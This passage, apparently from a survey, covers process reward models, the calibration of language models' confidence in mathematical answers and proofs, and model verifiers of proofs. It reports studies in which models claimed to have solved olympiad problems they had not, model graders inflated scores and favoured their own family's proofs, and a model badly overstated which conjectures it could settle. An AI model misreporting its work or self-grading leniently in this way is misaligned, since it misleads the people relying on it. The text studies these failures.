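One of their examples shows how much can depend on a single step. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution counted five ways for the bags to end up with the same contents, one for each color, out of 30 possible outcomes, and the scoring model accepted this step. But Bob has two balls of the color Alice moved, so there are ten ways, and the right answer is 1/3 instead of 1/6.

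### A valid step and a promising step

Human labels are expensive, so in *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with an automatic test. Their method takes a solution up to some step and has another model finish it several times. The "hard" label counts the step as good if at least one continuation reaches the known answer, while the "soft" label is the share of continuations that do. The team labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, using eight continuations per step.

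These labels measure whether a step is promising, not whether it is valid. Suppose the problem is to find the largest whole number that divides n⁵ − n for every whole number n. The answer is 30.

| Step | Is it valid? | Would continuations reach 30? |
|---|---|---|
| n⁵ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1)(n² + 1) | Yes | Probably |
| If 5 does not divide n, then 5 divides n² + 1 | No | Probably |
| n² + 1 = (n − 2)(n + 2) + 5 | Yes | Only if the completer sees how to use it |
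| For n = 2 the value is 24, so the answer divides 24 | No | Only if the completer corrects it |

The second step is false but leads directly to the right answer. The third step is the key to a correct proof because it splits the expression into a product of five consecutive numbers and a multiple of 5. A weak completer might still fail to reach the right answer from it, and the step would then get a bad label.

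Wang and colleagues compared their hard labels with their own judgments of 160 steps from grade-school problems. Agreement peaked at 86% with four continuations per step and declined when they sampled more. If a completer has a 10% chance of recovering from a bad step, at least one of four attempts succeeds 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57% of the time. With enough attempts, a step with almost any recoverable error would be labeled good.

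Later studies found both kinds of mislabelling. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes completers that repair an error and so give the faulty step a good label. *SCAN* (2025) points out that completers also make mistakes, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) notes that the labels depend heavily on the sampling model.

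The labels used to train a scorer affect what it does well. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained scorers on three kinds of label and gave them two tests. In ProcessBench, the scorer has to find the first wrong step in a solution. In the other test, it picks the best of eight solutions, and only the chosen solution's final answer counts.

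| Source of the training labels | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answer from best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model judging each step | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order of the scorers reverses between the two columns. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers did slightly better than any of the scorers, at 66.2%. But the gap in finding errors is large, even though the human-labelled set was less than a third the size of the others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuation labels make a process reward model more like a value model, which predicts future success. An assistant that presented such a score as the chance that a step is valid would be reporting the wrong quantity.

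Continuation labels are also less useful for proofs, which usually have no final answer to compare with a reference. Newer methods label validity more directly. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model verify each step several times and combines the verdicts, without a reference answer. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) starts from symbolic chains of reasoning and labels each step by whether it is valid given the steps before it.

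### Finding the first error

Zhang and colleagues used *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test with 3,400 solutions. For each solution, a model must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Human experts supplied the answer key. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores zero.

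The test stops at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps count as correct. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2 when x is 3, the next line may follow from x = 2 and still be false. The chain rule avoids this difficulty in the same way, because it uses the probability that each step is valid given that all the earlier ones are.

While building the test, Zheng and colleagues found that a right answer was a less reliable sign of valid reasoning on harder problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets. The 86% agreement for Math-Shepherd came from grade-school problems, where a right answer is the most reliable sign of valid reasoning. Zheng and colleagues' solutions came from 2024 models, but the problem persists.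 *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports that 66 of 996 solutions with correct answers had low scores for their reasoning.

ProcessBench consists mostly of problems with short answers. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It uses solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which were open-ended. Experts graded all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step as correct only if it was true, adequately justified and did not rely on an earlier mistake.

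Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. The chain rule makes this gap unsurprising, and independent errors would have left even fewer fully correct solutions. Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy was below the 58% rate across all three models, and even at 58%, eight independent steps would all be right only 1.3% of the time, or about once in 72 solutions. The errors were clustered, partly because the grading rule marked wrong every step that relied on a mistake.

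Because of the same rule, a score trained to predict the labels estimates whether both the step and everything it depends on are sound. Multiplying the scores would therefore count one early mistake several times, as in the example of the shared lemma.

Scorers that did well on ProcessBench did much worse here. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model from Zhang and colleagues, fell from 78.3 to 37.3 at finding the first error. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step. Such a verifier would give every step of a flawed proof a high probability, and the chain rule would turn these into a high probability for the whole proof. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on the same task. More recent models may do better still, but the drop from ProcessBench shows that good results on one kind of solution don't guarantee good results on another.

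### Product or minimum

Researchers usually combine step scores by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. If the scores are accurate probabilities that each step is valid given the earlier ones, the product is the probability that the proof is valid. The minimum is only an upper limit on that probability. For 20 steps scored 0.99 each, the product is 0.82, but the minimum is 0.99 and stays there however many such steps we add.

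The two rules can also rank proofs differently. A proof with 20 steps, each at 0.97 confidence, has a product of 0.54 and a minimum of 0.97. Another proof with 19 steps at 0.999 and one at 0.90 has a product of 0.88 and a minimum of 0.90. The minimum rule ranks the first proof higher, although the second is much more likely to be valid.

Multiplication makes no sense for scores that predict whether the final answer will be correct. If a model starts a ten-step solution with an 80% chance of success and nothing in the solution changes that, an accurate score is 0.8 after every step. The product would be 0.11, but the chance of success is still 80%, because each score already accounts for the remaining steps. The minimum happens to give the right figure here. Wang and colleagues used the minimum for Math-Shepherd, but *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product when it evaluates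 the same model.

The rule for combining step scores may hardly matter when choosing among solutions. Lightman and colleagues had their scorer pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, and it picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as negative, the minimum was slightly ahead, at 77.8% to 77.4%. These results only measure how often the top-ranked solution has the right final answer, so they can't show that either the product or the minimum is an accurate probability.

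The product also depends on how we divide the proof into steps. If we split a step scored at 0.98 into two, the new scores should multiply to 0.98, so each should be about 0.99. A scorer that gives both halves 0.98 makes the proof look worse only because it has more steps. Lightman and colleagues noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

A checker can also omit scores and accept a proof only if it can verify every step. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built a system that writes out the details of each step and the source of every theorem used. A step remains open until the system can justify it, and the system marks it as flawed only when it can point to a definite error. Sun tested the system on 21 research-level proofs, most of them attempts at the First Proof problems. It rejected all ten invalid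 proofs, whereas a model that judged each proof as a whole caught eight. It also failed to verify three of the eleven valid proofs, one of which relied on a convention that experts in the field take for granted but the system failed to recognize.

With so few proofs, the difference between eight and ten could easily be chance, and a larger study was less encouraging. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) found that judging each step separately did not improve a model's verdicts on proofs. The chain rule suggests a possible reason. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 18% of valid 20-step proofs. It can still accept a proof with one invalid step if it misses that step.

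### Are step scores calibrated?

Most studies of calibration have tested whether step scores predict the final answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) sampled continuations from partial solutions and compared their success rates with the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a smaller model in the same series. The scores were usually too high. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's solutions to problems from the AIME, an American competition, the expected calibration error was 0.35. Retraining the scorer to predict success rates reduced the error to 0.10.

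A scorer that sees only the problem and the steps so far can't be right for every model that might continue. In the same study, one small model solved 23% of a standard set of problems on its first attempt, and another solved 80%. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) therefore splits the error into two parts:

score − success rate of model B = (score − success rate of model A) + (success rate of A − success rate of B).

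Model A produced the training labels, and model B is now solving the problem. If the score is 0.85 and the success rates are 0.80 for A and 0.50 for B, the scorer accounts for 0.05 of the error and the change of model accounts for the other 0.30. The same work found that scores were more inflated on problems unlike those in training. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that its recalibration method generally reduced the error, except where the original scores were already well calibrated.

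Some scorers also estimate how reliable their scores are. The one in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) outputs an average score μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the score is more reliable. It then subtracts half of √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)) from μ. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.85 if κ is 8, and 0.885 if κ is 99. The adjusted score may be sensible for choosing cautiously among solutions, but it is no longer a probability. Reporting it as one would repeat Hume's mistake of treating doubt about an estimate as a reason to lower it.

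A model can also give probabilities for validity itself. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ask a model which step contains the first error, with "none" as an option, and read off a probability for each option. Suppose the model gives 5%, 20% and 5% to the three steps of a short proof and 70% to "none". This implies a probability of 0.95 that step 1 is valid, 0.75/0.95 that step 2 is valid if step 1 is, and 0.70/0.75 that step 3 is valid if both earlier steps are. By the chain rule, the product of these is the probability that the whole proof is valid. It equals 0.70, the probability the model gave to "none", and the calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent.

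On ProcessBench, Agnihotri and Kapoor's model found the first error in a solution somewhat better than a dedicated process reward model, with an F1 of 0.772 against 0.722. But a good F1 doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate. Their reported calibration error of 0.074 is for a different prediction, whether the final answer is right. They had first adjusted those probabilities using 1,024 labelled examples. After the same adjustment, the underlying language model without their training had an error of 0.141. On hard problems the estimates became overconfident, averaging 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct.

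Even well-calibrated step scores on ProcessBench would not show that an assistant's confidence in a long proof is accurate. ProcessBench solutions typically have fewer than ten steps, and a bias too small to notice in single steps could make the combined probability for a longer proof badly wrong. If an assistant gives each of 20 steps a probability of 0.99 when the true figure is 0.979, it will report 0.82 for the whole proof when the correct figure is 0.65. None of the results discussed here establishes that current frontier models give calibrated step scores on long proofs. To find out, researchers would have to compare the combined probabilities with expert verdicts on whole proofs.

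## Where a model's confidence comes from and how accurate it is on mathematics

Researchers have four main ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. They can ask the model to state one, read the probability it gives to the word "True", count how often its answers agree when it tries a question repeatedly, or estimate the figure from the model's internal activations. Most tests of these methods use questions with short answers, because a computer can mark them. Proofs are much harder to mark, and the figure from each method means less when the model writes a proof.

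### Two starting points from 2022

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence in each of its answers to elementary mathematics problems. GPT-3's mathematical strengths differed greatly from a person's, so it couldn't succeed by copying how people express doubt. After training, its stated confidence matched its accuracy reasonably well, and it stayed moderately calibrated on types of question unlike those in its training. They also found that the stated figures did more than repeat the probabilities GPT-3 gave to its own output.

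*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes P(True), the probability that a particular answer is correct, from P(IK), the probability that the model can answer a question, estimated without reference to any particular answer. "IK" stands for "I know". Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format, and P(True) worked better when the model first saw several of its own answers. Models trained to predict P(IK) generalized partly to new kinds of task, but their predictions were less well calibrated there.

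Someone with a finished proof needs a figure like P(True), whereas someone deciding which problem to give an assistant needs a figure like P(IK).

### Asking the model

Suppose we ask an assistant for the largest whole number that divides n⁵ − n for every whole number n, and it answers 30. We then ask how confident it is, from 0 to 100. The model takes the question, its answer and our request as input and outputs a few characters, such as "95". It generates them in the same way as any other text, so they need not reflect a calculation of the chance that 30 is correct.

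The confidence levels that models state often carry little information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models trained to follow instructions report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

A model's stated confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer, placing the same answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. The models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own, by 18 points on average for percentages and 27 points on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". An assistant that has just written a proof is in the position that inflated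 confidence, although the experiment didn't test proofs.

If a model is consistently overconfident, we can correct its stated confidence afterwards. One method, isotonic regression, uses questions with known answers to replace each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level, while keeping the levels in order. If answers given with 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, we read 95% as 70%. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), this method reduced the expected calibration error of four models' stated confidence, which had ranged from 0.16 to 0.27, to at most 0.032.

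For proofs, such a correction takes a lot of work because an expert has to grade each example. A confidence figure for a proof is also ambiguous, since 95% could be the probability that the theorem is true or that the argument is correct.

### The probability of "True"

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To compute P(True), we show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probabilities of the two words:

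P(True) = probability of "True" / (probability of "True" + probability of "False").

If the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to "True", 0.08 to "False" and the rest to other words, P(True) is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.90. Calculating P(True) this way requires access to the token probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

The probability a model gives its final answer can overstate how likely that answer is to be correct. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five small open models on simple mathematics questions and found that the probabilities of the answer's tokens were especially overconfident. A model can give an answer a probability close to 1 because it follows from the reasoning before it, even when that reasoning is wrong. If an assistant has just written "6 always divides n⁵ − n and no larger number does, so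 the answer is", the next token will almost certainly be 6, although the correct answer is 30.

Ma and colleagues got lower calibration errors by averaging token probabilities over the whole response. One of their averages is the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), which stops longer responses from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. But like an average over the steps of a proof, it can hide a weak point. If one token in a 1,000-token response had a probability of 0.01 and the others had a probability of 1, the mean would still be 0.995.

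These token-probability measures are even harder to interpret for proofs. The last line of a proof usually restates the theorem, so its tokens are very likely whether or not the argument is valid. An average over the whole proof also reflects word choice, since splitting probability between "hence" and "therefore" lowers the average without indicating any mathematical doubt.

P(True) avoids these problems, but it reduces a judgment of the whole proof to one word. A model shown the earlier argument that 30 divides n⁵ − n, which includes a false claim about n² + 1, could give "True" a probability of 0.99 because it recognizes the theorem. Asking specifically about the proof helps, but the model then has to check thousands of tokens before generating any text. Letting it reason first turns the question into a second-pass check of the proof.

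### Agreement among samples

We can also ask a model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If seven answers are 30, two are 6 and one is 10, the confidence in 30 is 70%. This method, called self-consistency, works without access to the model's internals and doesn't require the model to describe its own confidence. It assumes that when a model can't work out the answer, its mistakes will differ between attempts.

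Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this assumption on two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning. The comparison held the model's parameters fixed, so only the reasoning differed. The models answered every problem in five test sets eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem were identical:

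C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If six answers are wrong and four of those are 12, while the other two differ from it and from each other, C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4.

Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 0.10 to 0.19 on the harder AIME. It also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that both versions got wrong at least twice, so the increase was not only due to the reasoning model failing on different problems.

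With reasoning, the models also made fewer mistakes. The share of problems on which fewer than half their answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Majority voting therefore remained about as useful as before, relative to the room left for improvement. But when a reasoning model got a problem wrong, its samples were more likely to agree on the wrong answer.

Althoubi tried seven weighted voting methods that gave confident answers more weight, in 280 combinations of method, model and test set, and none reliably beat a simple majority vote. For the smaller Qwen3, a high answer probability predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when it was on.

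Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a poor guide to whether a proof is correct. If we ask ten times for a proof that 30 divides n⁵ − n, all ten will end with that conclusion, because we supplied it. Asking the model to prove or disprove the claim makes agreement more informative, but only about whether the theorem is true. Ten proofs could all reach the right conclusion using the same false statement about n² + 1. To compare the arguments themselves, someone would have to decide which differences in wording and method matter.

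### Probing the activations

As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula, often a weighted sum of these numbers, that estimates the model's chance of being right. Researchers fit the probe using questions with known results.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes on three families of small open models. They had each model answer each question 50 times and used one probe to predict the share of correct answers from activations at the end of the prompt, before the answer began. For one Qwen model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual shares. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state if asked.

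The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations. In the Qwen model, the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). So the model's activations contained information about its chance of success that its stated confidence largely did not reflect.

A low cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. So Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees expected for random sets.

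They then adjusted the model's activations as it stated its confidence, to push the stated figure toward the accuracy probe's estimate. On competition mathematics, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for a Llama model, from 0.351 to 0.033 for a Mistral model and from 0.360 to 0.107 for the Qwen model. The activations therefore contained enough information to correct much of the calibration error.

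Asking a model to rate and solve a problem in one response made the directions for accuracy and confidence in its activations partly opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the name is misleading because the written reasoning can't have caused the change. Their prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured the activations before the model had written anything.

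*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflation in models' stated confidence to a small group of components that raise it whether or not the answer is correct. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds evidence that a model evaluates how well an answer fits the question, stores the result near the end of the answer, and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. But the answers in that study were typically only a few tokens long, so a model may not store a similar summary after a ten-page proof.

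It is also unclear what a probe should predict for a proof. A computer can compare 50 short answers with an answer key, but each of 50 proofs has to be graded separately. Miao and Ungar acknowledge that open-ended text would require a different training target. Their probe also estimates something closer to P(IK) than to P(True), because it runs before the model answers and so gives the same figure for every proof the model might write, valid or not.

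### Hard questions and easy ones

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

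To vary difficulty without changing the kind of question, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also stated the chance that their guess would be within a certain number of years of the true age, and the researchers used US life tables to find the actual chance.

| Allowed error | Average stated confidence | Actual chance |
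|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The actual chance rose by 82 points between the two rows, but stated confidence rose by only 46. Michael and colleagues explain that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds too little to changes in difficulty. The life tables measure difficulty independently of the models' answers. If we instead called a question hard whenever the models got it wrong, overconfidence on hard questions would be guaranteed.

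None of the six sets tested mathematics. The nearest was a set of logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam, on which the models were right 58.6% of the time and overconfident. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares 12 models on standard and hard tasks, and all 12 were more overconfident on the hard ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 11 to 37 points for the GPT model, and the Claude model went from 3 points underconfident to 20 points overconfident.

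Subtracting 9 points from every confidence figure would remove the average overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found, but it would make the models even more underconfident on easy questions. Ma and colleagues found that a correction learned on one set of mathematics questions often didn't work on another set or another model. So an assistant whose confidence is accurate for homework exercises could still be badly overconfident about research problems.

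### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons for longer usually answers more accurately, so its confidence should rise too, but some studies find that it rises too far. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. They often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and they became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that the overconfidence of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 6 to 21 points on one set of questions as its reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. Those questions were about climate science, not mathematics, and asked the model to predict how confident experts were in a claim.

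Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that a model settles on a hypothesis early and writes each later step with that hypothesis already in its context, which makes the step more likely to support it. On this explanation, the model's confidence grows even if the hypothesis is wrong.

Their own data support this only weakly. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 47 trick questions at four levels of reasoning. From no reasoning to the heaviest level, the model's average confidence rose from about 95% to 98%, as the theory predicts. But its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, so its overconfidence fell from 49 percentage points to about 25.

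The calibration errors that Hiremath and Hiremath report can't be right either. At the heaviest level, they report an expected calibration error of 0.015, but average confidence and average accuracy differed by 0.245. The error can't be smaller than that difference, because overconfidence in some bins can offset underconfidence in others in the overall averages but not in the error. Only 42% of all responses were usable, and Hiremath and Hiremath warn that the model may have been more confident in those than in the rest.

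Other studies found no simple link between length and confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that confidence did not change consistently with length. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, reasoning raised confidence in both right and wrong answers, but longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence.

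These last two findings are compatible because reasoning can make a model more confident about a given question, while harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and lower confidence. Anyone who uses length as a sign of reliability therefore has to separate the effect of the reasoning from the difficulty of the problem. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), filtering out answers with low token probabilities seemed to detect errors, but much of what it detected was length, since shorter chains of reasoning were more often correct. Applied to proofs, such a filter might reject a careful proof because it is long.

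### Confidence that settles too early

A model can also be confident in an answer from the start, with its reasoning serving to justify that answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this by cutting each chain of reasoning off at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they prompted the model several times for an immediate answer and recorded how often it matched the eventual answer. If the match rate rose steadily, say from 12% to 99%, the reasoning seemed to contribute to the answer. If the rate was above 90% from the beginning, the answer was probably settled before the reasoning began.

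They then had another model look for logical flaws. On a test of common-sense questions, reasoning with premature confidence had 0.47 flaws per answer, compared with 0.17 when confidence grew gradually. The difference was much smaller on a science test (2.78 compared with 2.50). The difference persisted among correct answers, so wrong answers having worse reasoning does not fully explain it. In a number puzzle called Countdown, 13.3% of correct solutions with premature confidence contained a logical shortcut, compared with 6.2% of the others.

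Early confidence isn't always a fault, since a model may know the answer to an easy question. The four main tests also contained no mathematics, and another model flagged the flaws, so an expert might find different ones.

The measure doesn't work for proofs, because the task supplies the conclusion. A model asked to prove that 30 divides n⁵ − n is committed to that claim from the start. But the underlying risk may well be greater for proofs. If the student from the limit example asks for a proof instead of an opinion, an assistant has much more reason to look for steps that lead to the stated conclusion than for the tents that refute it.

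### One hundred conjectures

The hardest mathematical test of a model's confidence so far is the set of forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues collected from ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. On August 12, 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be relatively unknown and half better known, though not famous. The model gave each conjecture a probability between 50% and 99%, and worked on the list until September 1 with access to the literature, computation and parallel copies of itself.

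The main analysis excludes 13 conjectures. Eight had been settled before the forecasts. The model had solved two of these while preparing the list, and published work had settled the other six. The model had listed five of those six as open. Two conjectures were badly worded, and their answers missed the intended question. The last three were not clear true-or-false questions. The model succeeded on nine of the remaining 87 conjectures, and all nine results have Lean certificates. If we treat the problems as independent, the 95% interval for its success rate is 5.5% to 18.5%, far below its average forecast of 61.7%.

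| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The model was overconfident in every row. Forecasting the overall success rate of 10.3% (9/87) for every problem would have given a Brier score of about 0.093 instead of 0.351. That score is the average of (0.103 − 1)² ≈ 0.804 for each of the nine solved problems and 0.103² ≈ 0.011 for each of the 78 others. Nobody knew the success rate in advance, but even guessing 20% for every problem would have scored 0.102.

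Most of the model's error came from forecasts that were too high on average. The Brier score equals the square of the average gap between forecast and outcome, plus the variance of the individual gaps. The average gap was 0.513, which contributes 0.263 to the score, and the variance contributes the remaining 0.088 or so. Lowering every forecast by 51 percentage points would therefore have made the score slightly better than the 0.093 from a constant forecast.

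That small advantage reflects the model's ability to rank the problems. Its AUROC was 0.714, and it solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. But it solved only nine problems in total, and five of those came from two groups of related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled a slightly larger set of 92 problems, keeping related ones together, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Khaitan and colleagues also have no record of how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked harder on conjectures it had rated highly, its forecasts could have contributed to its success on them.

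The model often treated a promising route as most of a proof. For example, it had given 90% to a conjecture about the index of a minimal hypersurface, but could only reduce it to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. It had given 85% to another conjecture, but got no further than reducing it to two conditions on the signs of certain numbers.

The way the model selected the problems also widened the gap. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 conjectures but, for no good reason, estimates 55% for 100 of them and 5% for the other 900. Its average estimate is 10%, which is correct. But if we ask only for conjectures that it rates at 50% or more, we get the 100 it overestimated. Their average estimate is 55% and their success rate is about 10%, so selection alone produces a gap of about 45 points.

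The request for 100 conjectures above 50% may have added to this effect, because a model that could find only 30 good candidates would have had to inflate its estimates for the rest. So we can't use the 51-point gap to predict how overconfident the model would be about problems that someone else chose.

This doesn't make the forecasts any better, however. Calibrated forecasts stay calibrated even when we select them by their ratings. A mathematician who asks an assistant which open problems it could solve is making the same kind of selection, so the gap is the relevant figure for that purpose.

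The forecasts also came before any proof existed. They estimate P(IK) for very hard questions, and an attempt can provide much better information than the question alone. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) measured how well various methods predict whether a small Qwen model can solve a mathematics problem in at least one of five tries. The measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for solvable and unsolvable problems. Methods that needed no extra training and used only the question scored at most 0.57. The lowest token probability in a single generated answer scored 0.76, and agreement among five answers scored 0.78.

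ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was also much more reliable after it had tried the conjectures. It reported only partial progress on 75 of the 87. It produced 11 accepted answers across the larger set of 92. Nine solved the intended problem, and the other two were correct for the problem as worded, though the wording was flawed. But Khaitan and colleagues accepted an answer only after a separate instance of the model had checked it, and they don't report how many answers failed this check. We therefore can't tell from the study how often the model wrongly judged a finished proof to be correct.

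## What a model's check of its own proof is worth

When a separate instance of a model checks a proof, as in the study by Khaitan and colleagues, its verdict is evidence about the proof. The weight of that evidence depends on how often the checker passes valid proofs and how often it passes flawed ones.

### The weight of a pass

Suppose 60% of an assistant's proofs on some subject are valid. A verifier, a model that judges whether an argument is correct, passes 95% of the valid proofs and 30% of the flawed ones (its false acceptance rate). Out of 100 proofs, 57 valid ones and 12 flawed ones pass, so a proof that passes has a 57/69, or 83%, chance of being valid. A rejection is stronger evidence, because only 3 valid proofs fail, along with 28 flawed ones, so a rejected proof has about a 10% chance of being valid.

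The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate for valid proofs / false acceptance rate).

One pass raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.95/0.30 = 4.75, which is 83% again. If a second check makes its mistakes independently of the first, another pass multiplies the odds by the same factor and confidence rises to 94%. If the second check repeats the first one's mistakes exactly, it passes everything the first one passed, and confidence stays at 83%. If the second check copies the first verdict half the time and judges the proof independently the other half, another pass raises confidence to 88%.

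Repeating a check can't catch errors that the verifier always misses. If 60% of the proofs are valid and one flawed proof in five contains such an error, confidence in a proof that passes can't rise above 0.60/(0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20), or 88%, even if valid proofs always pass and repetition catches every other error. The same kind of limit applies to DeepSeekMath-V2, whose developers ran 64 verification passes on each proof.

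Confidence in a proof after a check also depends on how often the assistant's proofs are valid. On research problems where only 10% are valid, one pass from the first verifier raises confidence to 26%.

### Olympiad proofs in 2025

In early 2025, models were much worse at judging proofs than this example assumes. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts at each. Human experts graded the proofs, and the best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problems. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution.

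Three of the models also graded the proofs, with a marking scheme and a correct solution to consult. These are the average totals they gave to one another and to themselves:

| Author of the proofs | Human experts | o4-mini | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 19.0 | 18.4 |

OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs more than 20 times as many points as the experts did. But it inflated the scores of proofs by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 almost as much, so its main fault was general leniency. The scores from o4-mini, the third model used as a grader, were closer to the experts' overall, but it favored proofs by OpenAI models, including its own.

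Newer models report their failures more openly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of research questions with definite answers. On the August 2026 edition of that set, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol explicitly presented every wrong answer as a guess. Verifiers have also improved, but they still accept many flawed proofs.

### How often verifiers accept flawed proofs

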